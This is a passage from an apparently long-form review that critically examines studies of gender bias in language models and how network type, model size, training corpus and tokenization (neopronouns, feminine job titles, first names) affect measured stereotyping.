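where *C* is a count. If the context never occurred in training, both counts are zero and every word gets 1/*V*. Most five-word contexts in the test sentences probably never occurred in the training text. Once both sentences in a pair contain only unseen contexts from the point where they differ, they get exactly the same probability, provided they are equally long.

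The scoring rule counts such a tie as a preference for the less stereotyping sentence. If a proportion τ of the pairs are ties and the model has no preference in the rest, the score is

$$B=\frac{1-\tau}{2}.$$

Ties in 48% of pairs would be enough to produce a score of 0.26. This explanation also fits the other rows. Add-λ smoothing, like add-one smoothing, gives every word 1/*V* after an unseen context, and the two methods have almost identical scores. Kneser-Ney smoothing falls back on shorter sequences, which makes ties much rarer, and its scores stay near 0.49. Counting the ties would show whether this explanation is correct.

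The transformers trained on Wikipedia alone averaged between 0.40 and 0.49, depending on the configuration. A model that had learned nothing about stereotypes would also score near 0.5, though Kabir and colleagues describe such scores as resilience to bias. These transformers were smaller than the researchers' larger comparison model, a GPT-2-style network of 12 to 14 million parameters, and so smaller than any Ettin model. When Kabir and colleagues trained models on 1,000 stereotyped and 1,000 neutral sentences, the scores still stayed low. They conclude that a model has to become reasonably good at language before it amplifies bias. By the same reasoning, the main results can't establish that transformers resist stereotypes.

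Many of the scores are also too low for random guessing, which would usually score within 0.025 of 0.5 on 1,508 pairs. One possible reason is that whole-sentence scores include the words for the groups. The stereotyping sentence is usually about a disadvantaged group, and words for these groups may be rarer in Wikipedia. A small model that had learned little beyond word frequency would then score the other sentence higher.

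This could also explain the effect of the added stereotypes. The 1,000 sentences made up only 0.07% of the training text, but they raised the small transformers' average score from 0.433 to 0.524 in the comparison with the larger network. The n-gram models' scores barely changed. The transformers may have learned the stereotypes, or the sentences may have just made the names of these groups more probable. The effect isn't consistent even among transformers, since the GPT-2-style network's score fell slightly, from 0.513 to 0.491.

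Scores also differed between the Wikipedia versions. Transformers with standard attention averaged 0.34 on the 2018 text, 0.47 on the 2020 text and 0.45 on the 2024 text. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to changes in the text over time, and three separate samples from 2020 did give similar scores. But the three collections also differ in ways unrelated to the year. Each supplied about 1.5 million sentences, with an average length of 22 words in 2018, 29 in 2020 and 15 in 2024, so the 2020 models trained on nearly twice as much text as the 2024 ones.

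The study offers less evidence about gender than its size suggests, because its correlations with layers and heads cover all nine categories together. Gender fell in the middle of the categories, below sexual orientation and above nationality, but this ranking may partly reflect how the test sentences for each category are worded. Kabir and colleagues also counted gendered words near six occupations in the Wikipedia text. The association of men with doctors, engineers and professors rose from 0.07 to 0.15 on their scale between 2018 and 2024. The models' overall scores rose and then levelled off or fell, so they didn't simply follow this trend.

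### Recurrent networks and mixtures of experts

The available comparisons of Mamba with transformers are even weaker tests of the effect of network type. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained two Mamba models to identify a person's medical occupation from a short biography. They then found the five words most important to each decision and counted how many were gendered. For nurses, the proportion of gendered words was 0.058 in the smaller Mamba model and 0.042 in the larger one, compared with 0.24 for GPT-2, 0.11 for T5 (a transformer with both an encoder and a decoder) and 0.06 for RoBERTa. They conclude that Mamba depends less on gendered words.

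These models come from different developers and learned from different pretraining text, so network type is only one possible cause of the differences between them. The figures for the transformers also come from an earlier paper, which may have traced the decisions differently. GPT-2 and RoBERTa are both transformers, yet GPT-2's figure is four times RoBERTa's, which almost equals the smaller Mamba model's. The figures also don't measure gender representation in generated text, since a model that ignores *she* when classifying a biography might still make every nurse in a story a woman.

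Google's Gemma models allow a somewhat closer comparison because one company built both kinds of network. *RecurrentGemma* (2024) describes a network that combines a recurrent state with attention to nearby words and was trained on fewer tokens than the ordinary Gemma transformers. Google published RecurrentGemma's scores on several bias tests, and *Gemma* (2024) gives results for the transformer's first chat version. The bias test WinoBias has two sets of sentences, one much easier than the other.

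| Test | RecurrentGemma 2B, base | RecurrentGemma 2B, chat | Gemma 1.0 2B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 55.1 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| WinoBias, harder set | 58.4 | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| WinoBias, easier set | 90.0 | 75.4 | 91.1 |

The only large difference between the chat models is on the easier WinoBias set, where the recurrent model scored 15.7 points lower than the transformer. Its base version scored 90.0, almost the same as the transformer, and post-training lowered that score by 14.6 points, so network type probably isn't the main reason for the difference. These scores measure accuracy and don't show whether a model does better with stereotyped pronouns than with others.

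Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts networks, which replace each feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Different experts could in principle handle different kinds of text and learn different gender associations. A fair test would train this kind of network and an ordinary transformer on the same tokens, and researchers would have to choose whether to match the total number of parameters or the much smaller number that each token uses. Released models don't allow such a comparison. In Belem and colleagues' test, the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral leaned towards *he* about as strongly as OPT 6.7B, an ordinary transformer, but the two were trained on different text.

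## Model size and its interaction with the training text

Networks of the same type can differ greatly in size, which is the number of parameters (weights) that training adjusts. Developers enlarge a transformer by adding layers and lengthening the vector for each token. Neither change affects the direction in which the model reads context or its training objective, so researchers can vary size while keeping network type and training text fixed.

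In theory, a larger model copies the associations in its training text more exactly. Suppose nurses and mechanics appear equally often in a corpus, and the pronoun is *she* for 90% of the nurses and 10% of the mechanics. A model too small to keep track of occupations would do best by giving *she* a probability of 50% for both. Its average loss, the quantity pretraining minimizes, would be 0.69 per pronoun. A model that matched the proportions for each occupation would cut the loss to 0.33. Extra capacity would therefore let the stereotype gap grow from nothing to the 81-fold difference in the odds of *she* found in the text, but no further.

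The opposite prediction is that a larger model uses context better and so relies less on stereotypes. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives arguments for both predictions. Small models often use shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. On a test for this shortcut, the largest BERT model was 23 percentage points more accurate than the smallest. An occupational stereotype could be a similar shortcut.

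Both predictions can be right. The odds of *she* depend on the occupation and on any other clues in the sentence, and a larger model may learn both influences better. Stereotypes would then get stronger in sentences with no other clues and weaker in sentences that have them. Ali and colleagues cite such a pattern from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, where bias in decoders typically rose with size on ambiguous prompts but could fall on unambiguous ones.

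### Fewer errors, but more of them stereotyped

Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, tested both kinds of sentence on two sizes of RoBERTa and three sizes each of DeBERTa and T5. The ambiguous prompt was "___ worked as a nurse", with various occupations. For a male-dominated occupation *o*, the bias score was

$$\log\frac{p(\text{he}\mid o)}{\pi(\text{he})}-\log\frac{p(\text{she}\mid o)}{\pi(\text{she})},$$

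where π is the pronoun's probability when the occupation is hidden too. Dividing by π removes the model's general lean towards one pronoun. For female-dominated occupations, the two terms swap places. The average score rose with size in both RoBERTa and T5, as earlier work had found for GPT-2. (Technical problems kept DeBERTa out of this test.)

Winogender sentences do contain evidence about whom the pronoun refers to, and the larger models were more accurate on them. They also more often gave the same answer when only the pronoun's gender changed. Tal and colleagues also classified the remaining errors. They called an error stereotypical if the model was wrong when the pronoun conflicted with the occupation's stereotype but right when it matched, and anti-stereotypical in the reverse case.

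| Model | Stereotypical, as a share of all errors | Anti-stereotypical, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 17% | 3% |
| DeBERTa large | 29% | 3% |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa base | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa large | 21% | 1% |
| T5 base | 9% | 7% |
| T5 large | 15% | 5% |
| T5 3B | 16% | 1% |

A larger model can make fewer errors overall while a greater share of them are stereotypical. For example, if a small model made 200 errors and 17% were stereotypical, it would make 34 stereotypical errors. If a larger model made 60 errors and 41% were stereotypical, it would make about 25. The number of stereotypical errors would fall, but their share would more than double because other errors fell faster.

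Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way. The shares alone don't establish this for Winogender, but they can be turned into a stereotype gap like the one in WinoBias. When a model gets both sentences in a pair wrong, the errors cancel out, so the gap in accuracy is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{(s-a)\,E}{N},$$

where *s* and *a* are the two shares in the table, *E* is the total number of errors and *N* the number of pairs. For T5, *s* − *a* rose from 2% to 15%, so the gap grew unless the larger model made roughly 87% fewer errors. For DeBERTa it rose from 14% to 41%, and a reduction in errors of about two thirds would have been enough to cancel the increase. The evidence that stereotyping grew on this test is therefore better for T5 than for DeBERTa.

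### When the effect of size depends on the corpus

The developers of all these models had chosen the training text. To vary both text and size, Ali and colleagues pretrained BERT at four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on each of three corpora. The corpora were English Wikipedia, the English part of Common Crawl (a vast, unmoderated collection of web pages) and a mixture of the two. They trained each of the 12 models for 8,000 steps, using the same tokens for models that shared a corpus.

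The gender measure was the size of the gap between *he* and *she* for 28 occupations, again corrected for each pronoun's general probability. The gap increased slightly with model size among the Wikipedia models and seemed to decrease among the Common Crawl models. The models trained on the mixture showed no consistent trend.

This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one cause depends on the level of another. The following numbers are invented but show the same pattern.

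| Average gap in log-odds | Small model | Large model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Common Crawl | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of size, 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. The average effect of size across the two corpora is zero, as is the average effect of the corpus across the two sizes. But when either one is held fixed, changing the other changes the gap. With an interaction this strong, it makes no sense to attribute one percentage of the gap to size and another to the text.

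Some interactions appear when effects are measured in percentage points but not in log-odds, as in the earlier example of three jobs. The interaction in this table appears on both scales because the effect changes direction.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. Ali and colleagues found that masculine pronouns tended to appear with occupations more often in Wikipedia, significantly so for *professor* and *teacher*, and suggest this might explain the rise. But a general surplus of *he* should mostly cancel out of their measure. *Nurse* also appeared with feminine pronouns significantly more often in Common Crawl, so a larger model could learn stereotypes from that corpus too. Chance could account for part of the pattern, since the trends are slight and there is only one model for each combination of size and corpus.

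For their second measure, which did not reverse, they had the models complete phrases about some 50 identity groups, such as Muslim or elderly people, and used software to rate how negative the completions were. Negativity, which they treat as a proxy for toxicity, generally rose with model size and was highest in the models trained on Common Crawl. Common Crawl text was also more negative than Wikipedia about most of the groups.

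After pretraining, they fine-tuned every model to detect toxic comments and counted how often it flagged harmless sentences about each group. For every corpus, larger models had a lower median false-alarm rate and smaller differences between groups, although the rates for words such as *gay* and *queer* stayed unusually high. This fits the second prediction, since a larger model can use the whole sentence instead of relying on one word. The result is only indirect evidence about gender representation, because a more accurate classifier produces fewer false alarms for every group.

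### Newer open models

The models in these studies are small by current standards, and none is an ordinary decoder. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski et al., 2025), by contrast, tested 24 decoders from six families in 30 European languages. Its test sentences express 16 gender stereotypes without stating the speaker's gender. In English, the test compares the probability of "I am emotional," *he said* with that of "I am emotional," *she said*. It covered more than one model size in four of the families, and stereotyping rose with size in all four. The most detailed comparison covers five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 13 of the 16 stereotypes strengthened as size increased.

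This result supports the first prediction, which should hold for these sentences because the stereotype is the only clue to the speaker's gender. Rowe and colleagues also found higher scores in languages that a model officially supports, which suggests that stereotyping grows with general competence in a language. Models of different sizes within one released family can also differ in training text or training duration, but it would be surprising if those differences shifted scores in the same direction in four families.

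Other tests of recent models give less consistent results, partly because they measure different things. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 between the size of DeepSeek-R1 models and their agreement with psychological research on gender stereotypes. However, the smaller models in that family are Qwen and Llama models tuned on the largest one's answers, so they differ in more than size. By contrast, *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) reports that smaller versions of models were generally more confident when guessing a person's gender from their social circumstances. The paper presents this as a sign of stronger reliance on stereotypes, but the smaller versions could also just be overconfident.

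The relationship between model size and gender preference can depend on the form of the question, even for the same models. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) correlates parameter count with the strength of models' preferences between genders on five benchmarks. When models compared the two groups side by side, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82 on three benchmarks and not significant on the other two. When they judged each group separately, the correlation was significant on only one benchmark and negative on two.

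Larger models may also give fewer biased answers because they are better at the task. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about many kinds of bias, with "unknown" as one of the options. Accuracy rose from 39% for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 92% for the 12-billion-parameter version, so the larger model gave few wrong answers of any kind. Bias showed no simple trend with size. A weak model can also appear fair by answering "unknown" even when the text gives the answer.

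An effect of size also has to be larger than the variation between repeated training runs. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. The models averaged 58.5% on the gender pairs in a revised CrowS-Pairs, ranging from 56.9% to 61.3%. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia, trained on the same corpus, scored 58.4%, so more than doubling the size made no visible difference. Scores varied more across 25 one-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of text, from 55.0% to 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points against 1.3 for the repeated runs.

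The flat result for size is only weak evidence that size has no effect, because the 1-billion-parameter Pythia scored 57.8% before any training. An untrained model has learned no stereotypes, so that score must come from features of the sentences, such as how they split into tokens. Training then raised the score by less than a percentage point. A test that barely detects the effect of training on Pythia could easily miss an effect of size.

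### A regression across 39 models

Training a model for every combination of size, text, objective and tokenizer would be extremely expensive. Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023), in *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, instead took 39 released models that fill in masked words and described each by 30 factors, covering size, training objective, corpora and their domain, tokenization and language. They used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict each model's scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. A factor's importance is the share of the reduction in prediction error that comes from splitting the models by that factor.

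| Factor | Importance for CrowS-Pairs | Importance for StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.297 | 0.134 |
| Tokenization method | 0.191 | 0.356 |
| Masking whole words instead of single tokens | 0.162 | 0.169 |
| Ordinary masking of single tokens | 0.136 | 0.115 |
| Ignoring capital letters | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| Number of layers | 0.056 | 0.047 |

Size ranked first on one benchmark and tokenization on the other. No single corpus had an importance above 0.04, and domain had zero importance. These values don't show that the training text is unimportant, because the published fit matches the one for only the 19 English general-domain models. Domain didn't vary among those models, so it couldn't predict differences in their scores. The scores also combine all types of bias, so the ranking may not hold for gender.

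The direction of size's effect, which its importance doesn't show, depends on which models are averaged. Among the five highest-scoring models in each size group, the average CrowS-Pairs score rose from 54.9 for small models to 57.4 for medium and 59.1 for large ones. Across all models, the averages were 54.4, 53.3 and 53.6. Selection explains at least part of the first trend, because there were only six small models but 21 medium and 12 large ones. The top five of 21 will usually be further above their group's average than the top five of six.

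The deeper problem is that developers change several design choices together. BERT uses a tokenizer called WordPiece, trained on books and Wikipedia, and learned to predict whether one sentence follows another as well as to fill in masked words. RoBERTa uses byte-pair encoding, added news and other web text, and dropped the sentence task. If *x*₁ stands for the tokenizer and *x*₂ for the corpus, and the two always change together, then

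$$y=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2=b_0+(b_1+b_2)x_1.$$

The data determine only the sum of the two effects, so any division of that sum between them fits equally well. A decision tree may assign the whole effect to whichever factor it uses first.

Zhou and colleagues' results show signs of this instability. They measured fit with *R*², for which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With every factor included, *R*² for CrowS-Pairs was 0.594. It fell to 0.381 without the number of parameters, but was 0.587 when they also removed the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Removing the training objectives lowered it to −1.01, although tokenization had ranked above every objective. They acknowledge that they may have had too few models for firm numerical conclusions. More models would help only if some of them combined features that don't usually occur together, such as a BERT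 trained on its original text but with RoBERTa's tokenizer.

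## How splitting words into tokens affects gendered words

Tokenizers tend to split neopronouns, feminine job titles and less common first names into pieces, and models tend to do worse with split words. Both tendencies could arise because the words are rare, so it is hard to tell whether the splitting itself does any harm. Zhou and colleagues' regression can't explain how a tokenizer might change the gender of the people in a model's output.

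### Which gendered words tokenizers split

Ovalle and colleagues found an average fertility of 1.87 tokens per word across nine families of neopronouns, which differ a good deal. The researchers counted five grammatical forms of each pronoun, so *his* counts twice, as in "his book" and "the book is his".

| Pronoun family | Tokens for five forms | Fertility |
|---|---|---|
| *he*, *she* | 6 | 1.20 |
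| *ve* | 6 | 1.20 |
| *ey*, *ne* | 8 | 1.60 |
| *xe*, *ze*, *zie*, *sie* | 10 | 2.00 |
| *fae*, *thon* | 11 | 2.20 |

The neopronoun *ve* is a single token, like *he*, although it is far rarer. Its forms *ver* and *vis* are probably single tokens too, because many other words contain those letter sequences. A pronoun can therefore be a single token even if the model has not learned to treat that token as a pronoun.

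English rarely marks gender on job titles, but many languages do. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023), Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues asked native speakers to translate the 40 WinoBias occupations into pairs of masculine and feminine words with the same stem. They accepted 67 pairs in German, 54 in Hebrew and 45 in Spanish. The tokenizers of two translation systems usually split the feminine word into more tokens than the masculine one, and kept few feminine words whole.

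Feminine words are often longer than masculine ones, as with the German *Mediziner* and *Medizinerin*. The difference in token counts between masculine and feminine words was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine often changes a letter instead of adding a suffix (*consejero*, *consejera*). Feminine words are also rarer. In a sample of about a million sentence pairs, the masculine German words were nearly ten times as frequent as the feminine ones. Gender-neutral German forms such as *Mechaniker\*in* occurred only 7 times, compared with 1,351 times for feminine forms.

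First names show a similar pattern. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) collected 5,748 names from US voter files and found that BERT's tokenizer was more likely to keep typically male or typically White names whole. Whether a particular name is split depends on the tokenizer. For example, BERT's keeps *Nancy* as one token, but GPT-2's splits it into *N* and *ancy*.

### What a split changes in theory

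By the chain rule of probability, splitting a word doesn't in itself make the word less likely. Suppose a Spanish corpus continues *Soy* ("I am") with *médica* 40 times, *doctor* 35 times and *doctora* 25 times. *Médica* and *doctora* are feminine, so 65% of the speakers are women. A tokenizer with an entry for each word lets the model learn these proportions directly. If the tokenizer splits *doctora* into *doctor* and *a*, the token *doctor* follows *Soy* 60 times, and *a* comes next in 25 of those cases:

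$$p(\text{doctora}\mid\text{Soy})=p(\text{doctor}\mid\text{Soy})\times p(\text{a}\mid\text{Soy doctor})=\frac{60}{100}\times\frac{25}{60}=0.25.$$

The result is the same 25% as before. Lesci and colleagues prove that, in general, a model that has learned its text perfectly gives a string the same probability whether or not the string has its own token. Any disadvantage from splitting a word must therefore come from imperfect learning, the way a program picks tokens or the way a researcher scores them.

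Splitting feminine words into tokens could make them harder or easier to learn. A model that splits *doctora* into *doctor* and *a* has to make two predictions, and it uses the same embedding of *doctor* for doctors of both genders. But the ending *a* also follows *profesor* and *director*, so the model could learn to form the feminine even for titles that rarely occur in its training text. If *doctora* were a single token, the model would have to learn its embedding from occurrences of *doctora* alone.

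Decoding matters because most programs choose one token at a time. In the example, the two ways of splitting give these shares of women:

| How the program picks | *Doctora* whole | *Doctora* split |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 65% | 65% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 64% | 54% |
| Always the likeliest token | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the program writes *médica* if all the words are whole, because 40% is the highest probability. If *doctora* is split, the program chooses the shared token *doctor*, which has a probability of 60%. It then leaves off the *a*, which has a probability of only 42% at that point. The program therefore presents every speaker as a man instead of a woman, although the model's probabilities are equally accurate in both cases.

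Scoring methods can overstate the probability of either the masculine or the feminine word. Suppose a model gives the token *doctor* a probability of 60%, and the token *a* a 42% chance of following it to form *doctora*. The probability of *doctora* is then about 25%, which leaves 35% for the masculine *doctor*. A researcher who uses the token's probability for the masculine word gets 60%, because that figure includes every *doctora*. Some tests instead average over a word's tokens to avoid penalizing long words. The geometric mean of 60% and 42% is 50%, twice the true probability of *doctora*.

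### The measured effect of having a token

Lesci and colleagues measured how much imperfect learning costs in practice by comparing strings just inside and just outside the vocabulary. They built a vocabulary of 320,000 entries, ranked in the order in which the procedure added them, and kept the first 32,000. Strings on either side of this cutoff are about equally common. This is a regression discontinuity design, a method from economics and psychology for cases where a threshold decides who receives a treatment. They fitted

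$$Y=\alpha+\beta r+\psi W+\eta,$$

where *Y* is a string's average log-probability in the contexts where it occurs, *r* its rank, *W* is 1 if it has its own token and 0 otherwise, and η is an error term. The coefficient ψ is the jump at the cutoff.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings with their own token had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for strings without one. This difference of 2.88 means that having a token made a string about 18 times as probable. In the largest model, with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The effect was nearly the same in a model with 340 million parameters, so the benefit of size may level off. The effect dropped early in training and then grew, which is surprising because a perfect model would show no effect.

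This is the best evidence that splitting itself lowers a word's probability, since frequency can hardly explain a jump between neighbouring ranks. However, the researchers studied English strings of every kind and did not test gendered words separately. A factor of 2.7 would also change a model's choice of pronoun only in close cases. If a model gave *her* ten times the probability of a split *xem*, *her* would still be more likely than *xem* kept whole.

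### Giving *xe* its own tokens

Ovalle and colleagues changed the tokenization of one pronoun family in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and measured the effect on misgendering. Each test item states a person's pronouns, as in "Casey uses the pronouns he/him/his/himself", and continues with a sentence that needs one of them. The model's answer is the pronoun to which it assigns the highest probability among those with the right grammatical form, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

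Before any further training, the 70-million-parameter model was right 96.8% of the time for *he*, 71.6% for *she* and 0.7% for *xe*. The larger models scored at most 0.3% on *xe*. If the options were only these three pronoun families, random guessing would score 33%, so the models must have been avoiding *xe* even when it was correct. Che and colleagues found the same problem in LLaDA, a newer and larger model.

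The researchers call their remedy pronoun tokenization parity. It has three steps.

1. Add a vocabulary entry for each of *xe*, *xem*, *xir* and *xirs*, including the space before the word, so that the tokenizer treats them as whole words in the way it treats *her*.
2. Give each new token a row of random numbers in the embedding table.
3. Fine-tune the model on biographies from Wikipedia in which a program has changed some of the pronouns to forms of *xe*.

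They compared this with the same fine-tuning under ordinary splitting. Each version came in two forms, one that adjusted all the model's weights and one that adjusted only the token embeddings. These are the scores for *xe* when the program had changed 10% of the pronouns:

| Parameters | Split, all weights | Whole, all weights | Split, embeddings only | Whole, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
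| 70M | 14.5% | 37.8% | 16.8% | 53.6% |
| 160M | 15.6% | 30.9% | 20.0% | 51.8% |
| 410M | 18.4% | 56.2% | 19.9% | 40.6% |
| 1.4B | 17.9% | 45.0% | 15.5% | 36.3% |

Using whole tokens roughly doubled the score or more in all eight comparisons. Model size made no consistent difference, although the two smaller models did better when only the embeddings were changed, and the two larger models did better when all the weights were changed.

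For the smallest model, the researchers also varied the share of pronouns changed to *xe*:

| Share of *xe* | Split, all weights | Whole, all weights | Split, embeddings only | Whole, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 37.8% | 16.8% | 53.6% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 36.0% | 18.1% | 48.0% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 32.4% | 18.5% | 45.5% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 48.4% |
| 50% | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.5% | 58.4% |

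The paper's headline result is an improvement from 14.1% to 58.4%, but those two figures come from different types of fine-tuning as well as different tokens. Whole tokens raised the score from 14.1% to 26.7% with one type of fine-tuning and from 18.5% to 58.4% with the other.

Fine-tuning on five times as many examples of *xe* barely raised the model's score when the pronoun was split into multiple tokens. The score should have risen if a shortage of fine-tuning examples had been the only obstacle, so this result supports the view that splitting matters, at least in a model this small.

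The model that scored 58.4% for *xe* also got worse at the other pronouns, falling from 96.8% to 77.5% for *he* and from 71.6% to 58.2% for *she*. Its average over the three families was 64.7%, almost the same as the 64.2% for ordinary splitting with all weights adjusted. The trade-off was much better with 10% *xe* and all weights adjusted, where whole tokens scored 94.8% for *he*, 83.5% for *she* and 37.8% for *xe*.

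### Whole tokens or new embeddings?

A new token also has its own embedding, which no other word uses, whereas the split *xem* shares the embeddings of *x* and *em* with unrelated words. The improvement could therefore come from the new embeddings rather than from using fewer tokens.

A variant in the appendix of Ovalle and colleagues' paper helps to tell these apart. The new tokens were the same, but their embeddings started from the average of the matching forms of *he* and *she* instead of from random numbers. If having one token were all that mattered, this should have worked about as well. With all weights adjusted and 10% *xe*, it often didn't:

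| Parameters | Split | Whole, random start | Whole, start near *he* and *she* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 14.5% | 37.8% | 24.4% |
| 160M | 15.6% | 30.9% | 9.7% |
| 410M | 18.4% | 56.2% | 19.0% |
| 1.4B | 17.9% | 45.0% | 35.7% |

For the two middle sizes, whole tokens with the familiar starting point did no better than ordinary splitting, or even did worse. This may be because an embedding that starts between *he* and *she* is easier to confuse with them. A random embedding is unlike any other, so the model can easily match the *xe* in the prompt with the *xe* it has to write. When only the embeddings changed, the starting point had a less consistent effect. It helped one model, hurt another and made little difference to the other two.

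A grammar test gave more consistent results. The researchers inserted words such as *the* or *those* before the pronoun, as in "the fan asked the xem for an autograph", and measured how often the model preferred such a sentence to the correct one. The smallest model did so 89.5% of the time with ordinary splitting, 27.0% with whole tokens that started from random numbers and 26.0% with whole tokens that started near *he* and *she*. The larger models also made fewer of these errors with whole tokens, whatever the starting point. This is probably because the token *x* often follows *the* in ordinary text ("the x-axis"), while a token that stands only for *xem* would not.

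Having *xe* as a whole token seems to help a model treat it as a pronoun, but whether the model picks *xe* for the right person also depends on the embeddings. The paper's margins of error, about two points, reflect only the sample of test sentences and not the variation between repeated training runs. That variation could explain some of the uneven results across model sizes.

### Job titles in translation

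Eluz and colleagues studied existing words instead of creating new tokens. They tested OpusMT, a translation system, on 3,888 English sentences. In most of the sentences, *he* or *she* shows the gender of a person with a given occupation, and a correct translation uses the German, Spanish or Hebrew noun that matches that gender. They calculated a separate F1 score for each noun.

They then compared each pair's difference in token count with its difference in F1. When they compared the stereotyped form with the other form, the form with fewer tokens tended to get the better score. The correlations were −0.37 for German, −0.37 for Spanish and −0.41 for Hebrew, all statistically significant. When they compared masculine with feminine forms, the correlations were weaker (−0.25, −0.21 and −0.11) and none was significant.

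Frequency could produce these correlations without any effect of splitting. To check this, the researchers counted the nouns in the sample of a million sentence pairs, which comes from the same collection as OpusMT's training text. Frequency correlated significantly with both token count and F1 in every language, while the direct correlation between token count and F1 was significant only for German. They then tested whether token count and F1 were independent among words of the same frequency:

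$$F_1\perp\text{number of tokens}\mid\text{frequency}.$$

The test didn't reject independence in any language, with *p*-values of 0.78 for German, 0.62 for Spanish and 0.39 for Hebrew. Eluz and colleagues conclude that frequency is a confounder and that splitting doesn't contribute significantly once frequency is known.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is easy to overinterpret. A *p*-value of 0.78 means that data like these would be unsurprising if independence were true, not that independence is 78% likely. The data might be just as unsurprising if splitting had a moderate effect. If the true correlation between token count and F1, at equal frequency, were −0.2, an ordinary correlation test on 50 word pairs would detect it only about 28% of the time, and three such tests would all miss it 37% of the time. The correlation would have to be about 0.39 in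 size for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The problem is worse because frequency and token count are closely linked. Few words are common but split into many tokens, or rare but kept whole, so any comparison at equal frequency depends on those few exceptions. However, the frequency counts come from a sample, and errors in them would usually leave some confounding in place, making splitting look harmful when it isn't. The tests found no sign of harm from splitting, which somewhat favours frequency as the explanation.

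### Changing the translation system

Eluz and colleagues also intervened directly. They fine-tuned only OpusMT's token embeddings, for about ten minutes, on translations of sentences like "She is the doctor", with equal numbers of men and women. In another version they first added every masculine and feminine job title to the vocabulary as a whole token. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* reports these results, in which BLEU measures how closely translations overlap with human ones:

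| Measure | Language | Original | Balanced fine-tuning | The same, with whole tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for men minus F1 for women | German | 9.6 | −2.9 | 1.1 |
| | Spanish | 16.4 | 10.9 | 14.0 |
| | Hebrew | 12.3 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| Stereotype gap in F1 | German | 12.5 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| | Spanish | 16.7 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| | Hebrew | 40.4 | 35.1 | 40.7 |
| Translation quality (BLEU) | German | 31.4 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
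| | Spanish | 42.8 | 42.0 | 38.3 |
| | Hebrew | 36.0 | 35.8 | 35.1 |

Fine-tuning on balanced text narrowed the gap between men and women in all three languages with almost no loss of translation quality. Adding whole-word tokens brought the German gap slightly closer to zero but undid more than half of the improvement in Spanish and Hebrew, and it lowered translation quality in all three.

The stereotype gap again changed separately from the overall lean. In German, fine-tuning removed the lean towards men but raised the stereotype gap from 12.5 to 21.5. The gap also grew in Spanish.

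However, the experiment is a rather harsh test of whole tokens. The new embeddings replaced word pieces that the system had learned from its full training text, but they were trained only on short sentences with a single pattern. The loss of translation quality suggests that this training was not enough. A system trained with whole tokens from the start might do better.

### First names and the missing control

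An and Rudinger tested whether BERT treats people differently depending on the gender and race associated with their names and the number of tokens in each name. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations, in which the right answer shouldn't depend on anyone's name. They put 686 names into about 4.8 million questions and recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words. For example, when the person was called Nichelle, it chose wrong answers containing *violent* about 3% of the time.

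Each name has a list of 736 such rates. The researchers divided the names into groups with the same race, gender and number of tokens, and tried to tell which of two groups a name came from by comparing its list with the groups' averages. An accuracy near 50% would mean the model treated the groups alike. For almost all pairs of groups, accuracy was close to 100%.

Gender made a difference even among single-token names. The method separated male from female names more than 80% of the time when they were typically White, but couldn't do so when they were typically Asian. The number of tokens also made a difference among names of the same gender and race. An and Rudinger conclude that both factors matter independently.

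The study didn't match names by frequency, so the effect of token count may be due to rarity. In its counts for a sample of 608 names in BERT's pretraining text, names kept as a single token were more common on average. Names with two and three tokens had similar frequencies, so rarity is less likely to explain a difference between those groups. Many small differences across the 736 rates per name can add up to a reliable signal, so high accuracy doesn't mean a large difference in treatment.

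To find out where the differences arose, An and Rudinger fine-tuned BERT again on a set of questions 16 times as large, with names spread evenly over the groups. The groups remained easy to tell apart, which suggests that the model had learned to treat the names differently in pretraining. The experiment tested how an encoder answers questions, so it doesn't show whether splitting changes which names a model gives to the characters in its stories.

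### Where the split falls

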